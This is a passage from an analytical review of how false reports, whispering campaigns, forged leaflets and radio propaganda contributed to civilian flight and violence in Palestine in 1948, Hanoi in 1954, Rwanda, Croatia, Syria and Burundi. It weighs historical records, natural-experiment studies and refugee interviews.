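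Germany was still faking broadcasts in February 1945, when the Auckland Star's *Fake Broadcasts* (1945) carried a Reuters report of German stations posing as the BBC in Russian, German, French and Dutch. The correspondent thought the German-language station was trying to set the British and the Russians against each other, and did not mention any attempt to make people flee.

### Whispering, disease and massacre reports in Palestine, 1948

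For 1948, unlike for France and Germany, historians have an estimate from the time of how much each cause contributed. Around 700,000 Palestinians fled or were expelled during the war over the creation of Israel, according to the encyclopedia article *Causes of the 1948 Palestinian expulsion and flight*. The IDF Intelligence Service's *Migration of Eretz Yisrael [Palestine] Arabs* (1948), an Israeli army report finished on 30 June 1948, during the first truce, covers the period from December 1947 to the start of June. It counted 391,000 displaced people, with a margin of error of 10 to 15%, and divided the causes as follows.

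| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Attacks by the Haganah (the main Jewish force, later the army) and their effect on nearby places | at least 55% |
| Attacks by the Irgun and Lehi, two smaller armed groups, and their effect | about 15% |
| General fear | 10% |
| Various local causes | 8 to 9% |
| Orders from Arab authorities and armed groups | about 5% |
| Jewish whispering campaigns | no more than 2% |
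| Jewish ultimatums to villages | 2% |
| Fear of revenge after an Arab attack | 1% |
| Other causes, such as foreign fighters nearby | no more than 1% |

The figures are less exact than they look. Some are shares of the people displaced and others of the villages emptied. They also include only one main cause per village or person, although the service's own notes often list two.

The whispering was "friendly advice" to leave, which Jews gave to Arabs they knew. Yigal Allon, who commanded the offensive in eastern Galilee, later recalled having Jewish village heads spread word that large reinforcements had arrived and would burn the Arab villages. The neighbors who gave the advice did not hide who they were, so it was not black propaganda. They were exaggerating a real danger, since Jewish forces had already destroyed villages nearby.

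Two percent of 391,000 is about 7,800 people, which can be roughly checked against the village lists. In the Tel-Hai district, in the far north-east, the service gave whispering as a cause for nine villages, all of which emptied between 19 and 25 May. Together they had at most about 5,000 inhabitants before the war. For five of the nine, whispering is the only cause listed. For the other four, the list also gives mortar fire, threats, warnings or the fall of the nearby town of Safed. A tenth village, 'Abbasiyya, emptied on 25 May because its neighbor Mansura had, and Mansura had emptied because of whispering. The service's percentages would not include 'Abbasiyya under whispering, although cascade theory predicts this kind of flight.

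The intent is certain, since an Israeli army document describes the aim as making Arabs flee. The evidence that the whispering worked is better than for any of the radio campaigns. It emptied 18% of the villages in Tel-Hai, where it was organized and widespread, compared with 6% in the central region and 4% in the Gilboa district, where nobody planned it on that scale. But Safed fell on 10 May, and the intelligence officers noted that the friendly advice, like the ultimatums, came after fighting had made people more likely to leave. Some of the nine villages would probably have emptied that month anyway.

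Officers writing for their own army had little reason to play down a trick that had worked, which makes the 2% more credible as an upper limit. They praise psychological methods elsewhere in the document, describing loud explosions and loudspeaker broadcasts in Arabic as very effective, especially in Haifa.

Their notes on disease rumors suggest a larger effect than the table shows. They wrote that where typhus appeared, panic over rumors of its spread drove out more people than the disease did. Jewish radio stations had encouraged such fears. In *Why Did the Palestinians Leave, Revisited* (2005, first published in 1959), Khalidi found a Haganah broadcast of 18 February that announced smallpox in Jaffa, and another station's prediction on 27 March that cholera and typhus would break out heavily in Arab towns in April and May. The journalist Erskine Childers attributed the March broadcast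 to the Irgun, while Khalidi attributed it to a Lehi station. Some of the fear had a basis. Typhoid broke out in Acre in May, and in 2022 the historians Benny Morris and Benjamin Kedar showed that Jewish forces had contaminated water supplies there. People who left Acre because of talk about infected water may have been acting on a true report.

The killings at Deir Yassin, a village near Jerusalem, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Irgun and Lehi fighters attacked the village on 9 April 1948, and the intelligence service called the attack a "decisive catalyst" of later panic. The massacre was real, but reports exaggerated it. Childers, writing in 1961, gave the number of dead as more than 250, the usual figure then. Researchers at Birzeit University in the 1980s put it at a little over 100. Hazem Nuseibeh, who worked in Arabic radio news in Jerusalem at the time of the attack,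 told a BBC documentary fifty years later that Arab leaders had wanted the reports to include rapes that had not happened, and that villagers fled when they heard of them. If so, Arab broadcasters hoping to bring in the Arab armies caused flight by accident.

Khalidi, a Palestinian historian, gave a different account in a letter in The Spectator's *The Other Exodus* (1961). He reported from transcripts of the broadcasts that Arab stations consistently played down Jewish atrocities. Nuseibeh was recalling events from half a century earlier, and Khalidi was summarizing months of broadcasts in one sentence. The transcripts from the days after 9 April are a better source than either. But they could not show how many people fled because of the exaggeration, since a true report that fighters had killed a hundred villagers would have been enough to make many families flee.

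According to Childers, in *The Other Exodus*, Haganah radio also repeatedly told Arabic listeners that Arabs were fleeing in terror from places it named. The intelligence service wrote of an "evacuation psychosis" that spread like an infectious disease, and thought that refugees arriving from Haifa had carried it to Acre. The *Nature* team later applied the same comparison to 1789, using mathematics.

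### The dispute over Arab radio orders to leave

For decades Israeli officials attributed the Palestinian exodus to Arab leaders, who they said had ordered people by radio to leave so that Arab armies could advance. In 1958 Childers asked the Israeli Foreign Ministry for the evidence. The ministry promised to send it, but he had not received it by 1961. An Israeli official had pointed to a passage in *The Economist* about Haifa, but Childers found that the correspondent had not been in the city and was repeating someone else's account.

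The claim could be checked because the BBC had monitored Middle Eastern broadcasts throughout 1948. Childers went through the records and found no order, appeal or suggestion to leave from any Arab station. Khalidi had independently reached the same result, and later confirmed it with a second set of transcripts, from the CIA. Both found many broadcasts telling people to stay. On 5 May, for instance, Damascus radio carried a threat from the Arab Liberation Army, a volunteer force, to destroy the house and burn the crops of anyone who deserted their village. Khalidi also searched Arab League papers and three leading newspapers, and traced the story of an order to leave to pamphlets from 1949.

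The Israeli intelligence service, which had no reason to flatter Arab leaders, recorded the same policy in June 1948. Arab institutions tried to stop the flight with penalties, threats and propaganda, but failed, partly because officials took bribes for exit permits.

Transcripts of broadcasts can't rule out orders that commanders gave in person, by letter or by telephone, and there were some. The intelligence service listed four villages near the Sea of Galilee that emptied on 6 April on orders from the government of Transjordan. Several more, near Nazareth, emptied on 20 May after threatening letters from Arab irregulars. Benny Morris, the Israeli historian who found the report in the 1980s, argued in 2004 that local Arab commanders and officials had caused many thousands of women, children and old people to leave. He thought these early departures had badly damaged the morale of those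 who remained. The Palestinian scholars who reprinted Khalidi's article thought his argument revived a myth. They disagree about how much local orders mattered, and neither side now relies on the broadcasts. A correspondent in The Spectator (1961) had argued that there was neither an Arab policy of evacuation nor a Jewish policy of expulsion.

The Jewish Virtual Library, an advocacy site, collects Palestinian television interviews in which elderly refugees recall the Jordanian army or Arab radio telling them to leave for a short time. One man from Bir Ma'in remembered soldiers promising that his family would return in two hours. Such a promise, which proved false, could well make people leave more readily. For radio orders, though, the transcripts are better evidence than memories more than sixty years old, which decades of argument about such orders may have shaped.

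The state of the archives has also affected the dispute. According to the Palestinian scholar Muhareb, David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, asked a research institute in 1961 for studies showing that Arab leaders had encouraged the flight. One of the researchers wrote to an intelligence official that they aimed to prove this. The 1948 intelligence report, which would have contradicted such studies, survived partly by chance. MERIP's *No More Tears* (2004) notes that Aharon Cohen, who directed Arab affairs for the left-wing Mapam party, received a carbon copy in July 1948. Morris found a copy in a party-linked archive and published an article on it in 1986, after which Israeli officials closed it to the public, according to the Akevot Institute's *Migration of Eretz Yisrael Arabs*. The institute's researchers found another copy and published it in 2019, without the regional reviews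 that explained the causes of flight by district. Morris had found several factual errors in the report but judged it reliable overall.

### Forged leaflets in Hanoi, 1954

The most striking claim of success concerns the American campaign in Vietnam. *CIA and the House of Ngo* (2009), the agency's internal history, explains that the ceasefire of July 1954 gave the Communist-led Viet Minh the country north of the 17th parallel. For 300 days people could choose which side to live on, and between 800,000 and a million moved south. Edward Lansdale, an American air force colonel, led a small covert team, the Saigon Military Mission, that tried to weaken the Viet Minh and encourage people to leave.

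Shortly before the Viet Minh took over Hanoi in October, the team distributed leaflets there that appeared to come from the Viet Minh and told residents how to behave under the new government. The leaflets covered property and currency reform, subjects likely to frighten anyone with savings. According to the team's own report, which became public with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, refugee registration tripled the next day, and two days later Viet Minh money had lost half its value. The Viet Minh denounced the leaflets on the radio, but the team wrote that even most ordinary Viet Minh members thought the denunciation was a French trick.

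The claim about registration is hard to assess. The report gives no daily figures, so three times the usual number could mean hundreds of people or many thousands. People also had another reason to register that week, because the French were about to leave Hanoi and anyone who wanted an easy passage south had to hurry. Registering was not the same as leaving, and the migration had started long before. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Washington announced help for refugees in Indochina on 5 August, about two months earlier.

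The fall in the value of Viet Minh money is better evidence that people believed the leaflets, because the approaching Viet Minh takeover should have made that money more useful. Comparing daily registration records in Hanoi with those in a northern city that the leaflets did not reach would show whether the same belief also made people leave.

Lansdale's team had reason to report successes. HistoryNet describes an intense rivalry with the regular CIA station in Saigon, whose chief thought Lansdale an amateur. But the team also reported an embarrassing failure, in which Vietnamese soldiers it had sent in civilian clothes to spread a story about Chinese troops mistreating villagers in the north deserted to the Viet Minh. Weeks later the team heard northerners excitedly telling a story about Chinese misconduct, investigated, and recognized its own rumor with new details added. It could not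 tell how the story had got out or whether anyone had moved because of it.

Historians who study the migrants themselves give the leaflets much less credit. Roughly two-thirds of those who moved were Catholics, many from parishes that had fought the Viet Minh, and whole parishes often left with their priests. Peter Hansen, who interviewed Catholic migrants decades later, concluded that American propaganda had little to do with their decision. Villagers in the Catholic districts would seldom have seen a leaflet handed out in Hanoi. It is fairly safe to guess that they would have left without the propaganda, but much less safe to assume the same of a shopkeeper in the city.

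## Natural experiments: where radio signals reached and what followed

Because a radio signal can reach one village and miss the next, economists have sometimes been able to compare the two and estimate what would have happened without a broadcast. No such comparison is available for the Hanoi leaflets.

### Why hills help

Comparing listeners with everyone else would be misleading, because station owners put transmitters where they expect a friendly audience and people tune in to stations they agree with. If there is more violence near a transmitter, the reason may be that the owners built it where their supporters already lived.

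FM signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a hill between the transmitter and a village weakens reception there. Because the hill's location has no political cause, researchers use these differences in reception as a natural experiment.

1. They take the location, height, power and frequency of each transmitter and use a digital terrain map to predict the signal in every small square of the country.
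2. They calculate what share of each village has a usable signal.
3. They remove the statistical effect of distance from the transmitter and of the village's own altitude and ruggedness, which may go along with wealth or politics.
4. They compare villages only with others in the same district.
5. They check that the remaining differences in reception are unrelated to things that were fixed before the broadcasts, such as population density or distance from a main road.

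What remains is mostly the accident of whether a hill stands in the way. The economist Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, applied the method to the Rwandan genocide with this equation:

log(h) = βr + controls + district effect + error

Here h is the number of people in a village who took part in the violence, r is the share of the village with reception, from 0 to 1, and β is the effect of the broadcasts.

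### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, after the plane carrying Rwanda's president was shot down, Hutu extremists took over the government and organized the murder of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 people died before the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, won the war in July. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station launched the year before by allies of the extremists, broadcast throughout. Its presenters accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels and told Hutus they had to kill or be killed.

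Yanagizawa-Drott predicted RTLM's signal in squares of 90 by 90 metres and measured participation by counting prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the local courts that Rwanda set up to try genocide suspects. The data cover 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. Nationally, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for individual violence.

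Full reception was associated with 62 to 69% more prosecutions than no reception. But few villages had close to full reception, and the median village had a signal over only a tenth of its area. A more useful figure is therefore the increase associated with one standard deviation more reception, which was 12 to 13%. The villages of Vumbi and Kibingo, in the same district, show how small a typical difference is. Vumbi had reception over 5% of its area and Kibingo over 13%, so the equation predicts about 4% more prosecutions in Kibingo.

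Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of killing. Where RTLM led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived, which would make the estimate too low. Radio access might also have encouraged survivors to bring cases, which would make the estimate too high. But reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station and the new government's main outlet after the genocide, made no difference to prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 that asked mothers how many of their children had died. Among families that had lived in the same village during the genocide, more sons had died where RTLM reception was better.

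The broadcasts also affected villages that could not receive them. When the share of people within 10 km who had reception rose by 18 percentage points, militia prosecutions rose by about 48%. Reception in villages further away had no effect, and reception nearby had no effect on violence by individuals. Yanagizawa-Drott argues that the radio persuaded some militia members, who then recruited others nearby. Some of the spillover may instead come from militiamen travelling to attack other villages, since the courts tried people where the crime took place. One killer recalled militiamen arriving by car from surrounding areas to lead the larger attacks.

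Adding both effects together, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 prosecutions to RTLM, or 9.9% of the total. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence. Roughly 16,000 of the 22,000 militia cases came from spillover. That figure is imprecise because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the spillover effect is only about a quarter of the central estimate. The effect on individual violence, which accounts for more than half of the 51,000, is even less certain because its 95% interval includes zero. The total also depends on the assumption that the extremists would not have replaced RTLM if it had gone silent.

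The estimate covers everything RTLM broadcast, true or false. RTLM falsely claimed that Tutsi neighbors were plotting, but its message that the government would not punish killers was true, and a signal map cannot be used to separate the effects of the two. The estimate also does not measure how many people fled. The broadcasts made both staying and leaving more dangerous for Tutsis, since RTLM sometimes gave out the license plate numbers of people trying to escape.

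### Straus's case against a large effect

Many writers had given RTLM a large part in the genocide, and some called it "radio machete". In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus tested that idea against the station's reach, the timing of the violence and the accounts of people who took part.

Straus's evidence on reach comes from a technician's testimony at the trial of RTLM's founders. The technician described a 100-watt transmitter that covered Kigali, the capital, and a few areas nearby, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe in the west. Killing took place in many areas that neither would have reached. Yanagizawa-Drott's data, from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, list a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe and a 100-watt one in Kigali. The two accounts cannot both be right. An error in the signal map would probably hide a real effect more often than it would create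 a false one, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figure of 9.9%.

Straus found that violence began in different regions at different times, and none of four possible maps of RTLM's range explained the pattern. Most of the killing took place in April, whereas the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. This difference in dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the 34 available transcripts certainly come from the first month of the genocide.

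Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons in 2002. Of the 176 who answered the question about radio, 85% said it had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as their main reason. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. A prisoner looking for an excuse could easily have blamed the radio, so these answers deserve some weight.

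They do not contradict the spillover, though. A farmer recruited at a market by a militia leader would truthfully say that he took part because of the leader, even if the leader had acted because of RTLM. In Straus's survey, the men who said the radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led it. This is consistent with RTLM inciting leaders who then recruited others, but the same pattern would appear if the most violent men had been the keenest listeners all along.

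Straus concluded that the station's effect was "marginal but real". An updated version of Straus's argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's article, kept essentially the same conclusion. The two positions are closer than they appear, since if RTLM caused a tenth of the participation, other factors caused the rest. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), commenting on an earlier draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, pointed out that measuring the station's local effect could not refute Straus's main claim that the broadcasts mattered only in a setting that was already violent.

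### Whether a signal means a listener

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objected that Yanagizawa-Drott had data on where people could receive RTLM but not on who listened. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that men carried radios to the fields and that neighbors listened together. In Rwanda, one militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. If farmers from Vumbi and Kibingo all worked on high slopes with good reception, the two villages may have heard RTLM equally often.

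This is a fair criticism, but it does not explain away the result. If reception had nothing to do with listening, Yanagizawa-Drott should have found no effect. Sharing and carrying radios would make a real effect look smaller. A false effect would require an error correlated with both terrain and violence, and Danning suggests one possible source. A government program had moved most rural households to hillsides or valley floors. If terrain influenced who went where, the errors in the signal map may not be random.

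Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, also tested whether reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model on three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. The model correctly identified which of two villages had more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% of the time without it. For militia violence, the figure was 63.7% either way.

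The test would be damaging to a claim that RTLM was the main cause of the genocide, but much less so to a claim that its effect was 12 or 13%. Villages differ in prosecutions for many larger reasons, starting with population, so knowing about reception would seldom change which of two villages the model ranked higher, even if the effect were real.

Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared communes, the districts that contain the villages, and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing. Comparing communes loses the advantage of comparing nearby villages whose reception differed because of hills. Reception was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsis and the rebels arrived sooner, so a comparison between regions could easily hide an effect. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm did find that violence started sooner in communes with better coverage, which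 counts against Straus's reading of the timing. Yanagizawa-Drott gave Danning the data and code but does not appear to have published a reply.

### Serbian radio in Croatia

In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues asked people in Croatian villages near the Serbian border whether they listened to Serbian public radio. This was more than a decade after the war of 1991 to 1995, but the broadcasts were still nationalistic, and Croats could follow them because the languages are so close. Among villagers who said they could receive the station, 78% listened at least occasionally, many apparently for the music.

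The team checked reception with an ordinary radio in 139 villages and predicted it for 417. Where Serbian radio came in, more people voted for extreme Croatian nationalist parties in 2007, and graffiti insulting Serbs was more common. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. The team estimated that Serbian radio changed the votes of 3 to 4% of the people who heard it.

They then had 80 Croatian students listen to recordings. Some heard only Croatian stations, while others heard a mix that included Serbian ones. Those who heard Serbian radio expressed more hostility to Serbs afterwards, especially if they heard the nationalistic public station.

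The broadcasts were for listeners in Serbia, so the reaction in Croatia was probably unintended. A report can therefore raise tension among people its author did not mean to reach, and research that looks only at the sender's intentions would miss this effect. But the outcomes measured were votes, graffiti and attitudes, not violence or flight.

### Messages that brought fighters home

In central Africa, radio broadcasts encouraged members of the Lord's Resistance Army to escape. Joseph Kony founded the rebel group in northern Uganda in 1988, and it abducted children and forced them to fight. Uganda offered its members an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. According to *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2017), stations in northern Uganda began broadcasting appeals from parents, reassurance from former fighters and instructions for surrendering safely. After a military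 offensive in 2008 scattered the rebels across three neighboring countries, the United Nations and aid groups expanded the broadcasts there. One station in the Central African Republic had been running on a car battery before its range grew to almost 200 km in 2011.

Armand and colleagues divided the region into 14 by 14 km squares and followed each one from 2008 to 2015. They could compare the same square before and after the messages began because stations opened at different times. This comparison controls for permanent differences between places, an advantage over the Rwandan study, which had data from only one point in time.

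According to the published totals in the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), the messages prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people known to have returned. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%. The broadcasts worked better when cotton prices were high and worse when peanut prices were high, though the researchers could not fully explain why. According to Good Authority, messages aimed at particular commanders were the most successful.

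This is the closest any of the radio studies comes to measuring movement, and it provides a check on people's stated reasons for leaving. In a 2013 survey by Invisible Children, an American charity that helped build the stations, 89% of returnees said the messages had influenced their decision to escape. The signal maps imply that only about 14% of returns happened because of the messages. Both figures may be right, since a message can influence someone who would have escaped anyway. The charity had an interest in a high number, but even a neutral interviewer would learn little from the same question about T₀, the time when the person would otherwise have left.

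The study is also the best support for Danning's criticism. In two counties of South Sudan, 65% of households had heard the messages, although only 27% could receive the signal at home. If Rwandans listened in the same way, much of RTLM's audience lived in villages that the signal map shows as unreached, and the true effect was probably larger than Yanagizawa-Drott estimated.

The messages were largely true, because the amnesty was real, but the families' promises of a welcome were sometimes too hopeful. Many home villages were reluctant to forgive returning fighters. Nobody has estimated whether the more hopeful messages brought back more people than the factual ones.

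### RTLM and the exodus to Goma

RTLM may also have directly caused flight among the Hutu population it claimed to protect. In mid-July 1994, as the RPF closed in on the north-west, between 800,000 and a million Rwandans crossed into the Zairean town of Goma in less than a week. Cholera and dysentery killed about 50,000 of them within about a month.

Survivors, aid workers and journalists have described RTLM presenters warning that RPF rebels would slaughter every Hutu they caught. These accounts fit an analysis of taped broadcasts, cited by Yanagizawa-Drott, which found that reports of RPF atrocities were among the most common inflammatory statements. The prediction of extermination was false, and in late 1996 hundreds of thousands of refugees went home and survived. But RPF soldiers did kill thousands of civilians in 1994, probably tens of thousands, so families also had real grounds to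 fear them.

The refugees also had other reasons to flee. The defeated army was retreating through their villages. Local officials told whole communities to leave and often led them out, and militiamen threatened people who stayed. Many who had taken part in the killing expected revenge or punishment. These pressures came in the same few days as the broadcasts and from the same political movement, so even an honest and careful witness could not say which was decisive.

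An earlier flight suggests that RTLM was not essential. At the end of April, more than 200,000 people crossed from south-eastern Rwanda into Tanzania in about a day, ahead of the same rebel army. If the technician was right about the transmitters, RTLM's signal hardly reached that area. People there may have heard its stories from others, but the rebels' approach and local leaders' orders were enough to start a mass flight with little direct exposure to the broadcasts.

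Danning quotes a survey that comes closest to measuring displacement by region. It found that people farming in Rwanda at the end of 1995 had spent an average of four months away from home, ranging from three or four weeks in the south-west to about 55 weeks in the north-west. The north-west had RTLM's transmitter on Mount Muhe, but also the road to Goma and the political base of the defeated government, whose supporters had the most to fear. The survey also left out everyone who was still in Zaire.

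### Flight as an outcome

No published study appears to have compared how many civilians fled from places that could receive a broadcast with how many fled from places that could not. The radio studies measure prosecutions, deaths, votes and defections. Evidence that a false broadcast made civilians leave home therefore comes from testimony and from inference about what frightened people would do.

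In Rwanda, combining the map of RTLM's signal with village records of who left in July 1994 would not isolate the effect of the station's false warnings. If RTLM led more men in a village to join the killing in April, more of them would have had reason to fear arrest in July, and the village might have emptied for that reason even if nobody believed the reports of RPF massacres. By most accounts the station also left Kigali in early July and went on broadcasting from the north-west, so a map of its April signal would be wrong for the weeks of the July flight. Hundreds of thousands of people were also already on the road, hearing the radio far from the villages where the records would place them.

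Changes in reception over time would suit this question better than differences caused by hills. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used changes in reception caused by sunspots to study BBC broadcasts to Italy during the Second World War, and found a link between the broadcasts and resistance activity. A similar study of flight would need data on which false warning went out on which day, where people could hear it, and how many left each place over the next few days. Mobile phone records can now show how many people left in some wars. Data on the warnings are harder to get, because researchers must first establish that each warning was false.

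## Interviews and surveys: what people in war zones believed and why they left

To learn why civilians fled, researchers have mostly had to ask them. Political scientists and aid groups have questioned civilians in several wars, usually about which rumors they believed and less often about what made them leave.

### Who believes rumors

Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017), in *Rumor Has It*, surveyed people in parts of Thailand and the Philippines affected by insurgency. People varied widely in which unverified reports they accepted. Their worldview, how threatened they felt, and whether they had heard a rumor before predicted whether they believed it. Greenhill and Oppenheim found no evidence that education, income, age or gender mattered.

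All three factors would make a hoax warning more believable in a bombarded city. It fits what residents already think of the army bombing them, it arrives when they are afraid, and they may see it several times within an hour as people forward it. The effect of repetition seems to conflict with the false-alarm effect, which makes repeated warnings less believable. But hearing a rumor often is different from finding out that it was false. People may never learn the truth about a rumored conspiracy, whereas an evacuation warning usually has a deadline, after which they can see whether a strike came.

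People who were more receptive to rumors were also more likely to think the conflict could not be resolved. Either could lead to the other. If rumors make a war seem endless, they could also make people less willing to wait for it to end, and so more likely to leave for good.

*How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (Schon, 2020) draws on more than 200 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey. When these refugees heard something new in Syria, they compared it with what they knew, considered who was telling them, and talked it over with others. These checks usually failed to separate evidence from rival leaders' stories about the war, and those stories strongly influenced which rumors people believed. The checks still limited what leaders could get away with saying.

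### Feeling able to tell true from false

The political scientist Daniel Silverman reached a more hopeful conclusion from Schon's 179 interviews with refugees in Turkey. In *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War*, he reports that 73.7% of them thought they could tell accurate information from rumors and falsehoods while in Syria.

Schon had also asked for examples of things people had heard and either believed or did not believe, and 96 people gave 182 claims. Silverman classified 35% as favoring the rebels, 24% as favoring the government and 42% as favoring neither. The refugees had believed about half of the neutral claims, fewer of the pro-rebel ones and fewest of the pro-government ones. Most of them opposed President Bashar al-Assad, which makes their distrust of the government unsurprising, but they were also wary of claims from the side they preferred. Killings,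 battles and changes in who held territory were among the most common topics. Rumors that Assad or another senior official had been killed kept coming back, and people almost always knew they were false.

Refugees who had seen more of the war were more confident. In Silverman's model, the chance of being confident is about 60% for someone who had witnessed no battle, beating or killing, and about 90% for someone who had witnessed all three. The chance also rises from about 30% to about 90% as time spent in wartime Syria increases from almost nothing to 2,000 days. Silverman thinks people learn by comparing what they hear with what they see, and 44% of the interviews contained evidence of this. For instance, a refugee from Aleppo heard that there were bodies in a nearby park, did not believe it, went to look, and found them.

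This is good evidence about confidence, but, as Silverman acknowledges, nobody tested whether the confident refugees were right. The result for time spent in Syria is also hard to interpret. Schon conducted all the interviews within about five months, so the refugees who had spent longest in the war had also left it most recently. They may have been more confident because their memories were fresher, or because the people who felt least able to work out what was happening had left first.

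Even if experience makes people better judges, it may not help them much with warnings. The man in Aleppo could walk to the park and look because the killing had already happened, but nobody can check a planned air strike that way. Another refugee from Aleppo heard that the government was about to close the only crossing between the two halves of the city. He did not believe it, and then the crossing closed. Reports about ways out matter most to someone deciding when to leave.

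Silverman also notes that the government spread false claims among Alawites, Christians and Druze that attacks were imminent, to frighten these minorities into staying loyal. Most of Schon's interviewees were Sunni Arabs who opposed the government, so the interviews include little from the people who received the false warnings.

### Who left Syria early

In an earlier paper on the same interviews, Schon examined when each person first left home. About a third of the refugees thought they had *wasta*, an Arabic word for connections that can get someone out of trouble. They left in July 2013 on average, a year earlier than the others. One of them said that anyone with an uncle in the army would get through every checkpoint.

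To allow for other differences between people, Schon used a Cox proportional hazards model. In this model, the rate at which people who are still at home leave in month t is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is a baseline rate that everyone shares, each x is a characteristic of the person, and each β measures its effect. For *wasta*, β was 0.79. Since e^0.79 is about 2.2, a person with connections who was still at home was about 2.2 times as likely to leave in any given month as a similar person without them. No other characteristic had a statistically significant effect, not even the violence people had suffered or witnessed, which most observers would expect to matter most.

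The result for connections is less secure than it looks, because Schon estimated 24 effects from only 111 people. Even if none of the effects were real, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would look this strong, but Schon had a specific reason to expect this one. A bigger worry is that refugees who had passed the checkpoints without trouble may have concluded afterwards that they must have had connections.

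Schon asked in the questionnaire whether people had heard about violence on the roads they used between first thinking of leaving and finishing the journey. Schon combined the answers with actual checkpoints and fear of looting in an index of obstacles, but nobody recorded whether the reports were true. The interviews therefore can't show whether false reports about the roads kept anyone at home.

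The interviews include one family that fled as an indirect result of a false report about its members. The secret police accused the father and an uncle of passing on security information and jailed them for a week, until an acquaintance with *wasta* (influential connections) got them out. The father was so frightened that the family then left for Lebanon.

### Burundians who fled a war that did not come

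Burundians have given some of the most direct testimony that rumors made them flee. In April 2015 the ruling party announced that President Pierre Nkurunziza would seek a third term, and protests and a failed coup followed. More than 315,000 people had left the country by late 2016, many of them from rural areas that seemed fairly calm. *I know the consequences of war* (Hovil and Bueno, 2016) describes 117 interviews from May and June 2016 in Burundi and in and around a refugee camp in Tanzania.

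Many interviewees had fled from beatings, killings or lists of wanted protesters, but others had been in no direct danger. One woman in Makamba province said her family fled "only because of conflicting information passing over the radios", and that they were most scared by seeing people from a neighboring commune pass by on their way out. An elderly woman left because everyone else in her village had gone. A widow mentioned both rumors and departing neighbors. These accounts closely match the threshold and cascade models, and they show why it is hard to separate the effect of a rumor from the effect of neighbors who believed it and left.

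Prophecies also circulated in leaflets and on WhatsApp and YouTube, predicting mass bloodshed that only refugees would escape. One young man said they had persuaded him to flee, while skeptics suspected the opposition of using them to get people to leave.

The rumored war had not broken out by the end of 2016. But the United Nations had documented 564 extrajudicial executions by August, so the people who fled had overestimated a real danger. Many had also lived through the massacres of 1972 or the civil war of the 1990s. One man remembered that the war in 1993 had also begun with what sounded like rumors. In Bayesian terms, people with these memories started with a higher estimate of the chance of war, so a weaker report was enough to make them leave.

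Hovil and Bueno, unlike Schon, included people who had stayed. Some had thought the rumors less credible, and others knew how hard exile was and preferred to wait. A man in Rutana province stayed because he had heard that many children were dying in the camps. That report was at least partly true, since another man said three of his children had died of illness there.

The interviews do not reliably show that people who believed the rumors left and people who doubted them stayed, because everyone was speaking a year later, when it was clear that full-scale war had not come. Someone who had stayed out of inertia could now remember having been skeptical, and someone who had sold rice fields and fish ponds to pay for the journey had a reason to remember the rumors as convincing. Hovil and Bueno do not give the share of people who named each reason, so their interviews show that rumors contributed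 to the flight but not how much.

Refugees may also choose reasons that will not harm their claims. Few said poverty was their main reason for leaving, and Hovil and Bueno suggest that some knew that people fleeing hardship do not qualify as refugees. Those who suspect that a rumor is an even weaker ground for refugee status may mention the police first, in which case interviews in camps would understate the role of rumors.

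Later arrivals gave different reasons. In June 2017 the International Refugee Rights Initiative, which had also published Hovil and Bueno's report, interviewed 30 Burundians who had recently reached Uganda. They had left mainly because of abuse by the ruling party's youth militia and the killing or disappearance of relatives. The sample was small and the earlier interviews took place in a different country, so this is weak evidence that people's reasons for leaving had changed. But it is consistent with the idea that rumors cause people to flee early in a crisis, before most of them have been harmed.

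### Large surveys that stop short of departure

Larger surveys have asked about rumors but not about leaving home. The Sentinel Project, a nonprofit that runs a rumor-checking program in South Sudan and Uganda, has published two. *Reports from Rhino Camp* (Samuel, Martin and Tuckwood, 2019) covers 416 people in and around a Ugandan refugee settlement, four-fifths of them South Sudanese. *Survey Findings Critical Insights on Communication Trust and Misinformation in South Sudan* (2025) covers 1,808 people in six towns.

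| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel and colleagues | Heard any rumors in the past 12 months | 58.4% yes |
| Samuel and colleagues | Took any action to check (asked of those who had heard one) | 41.5% yes |
| Samuel and colleagues | How much rumors have contributed to violence and instability | 73.6% strongly, 22.1% moderately, 4.3% not at all |
| The Sentinel Project | How often they meet rumors | 33.4% daily |
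| The Sentinel Project | Passed on rumors about violent conflict without checking | 41.4% yes |
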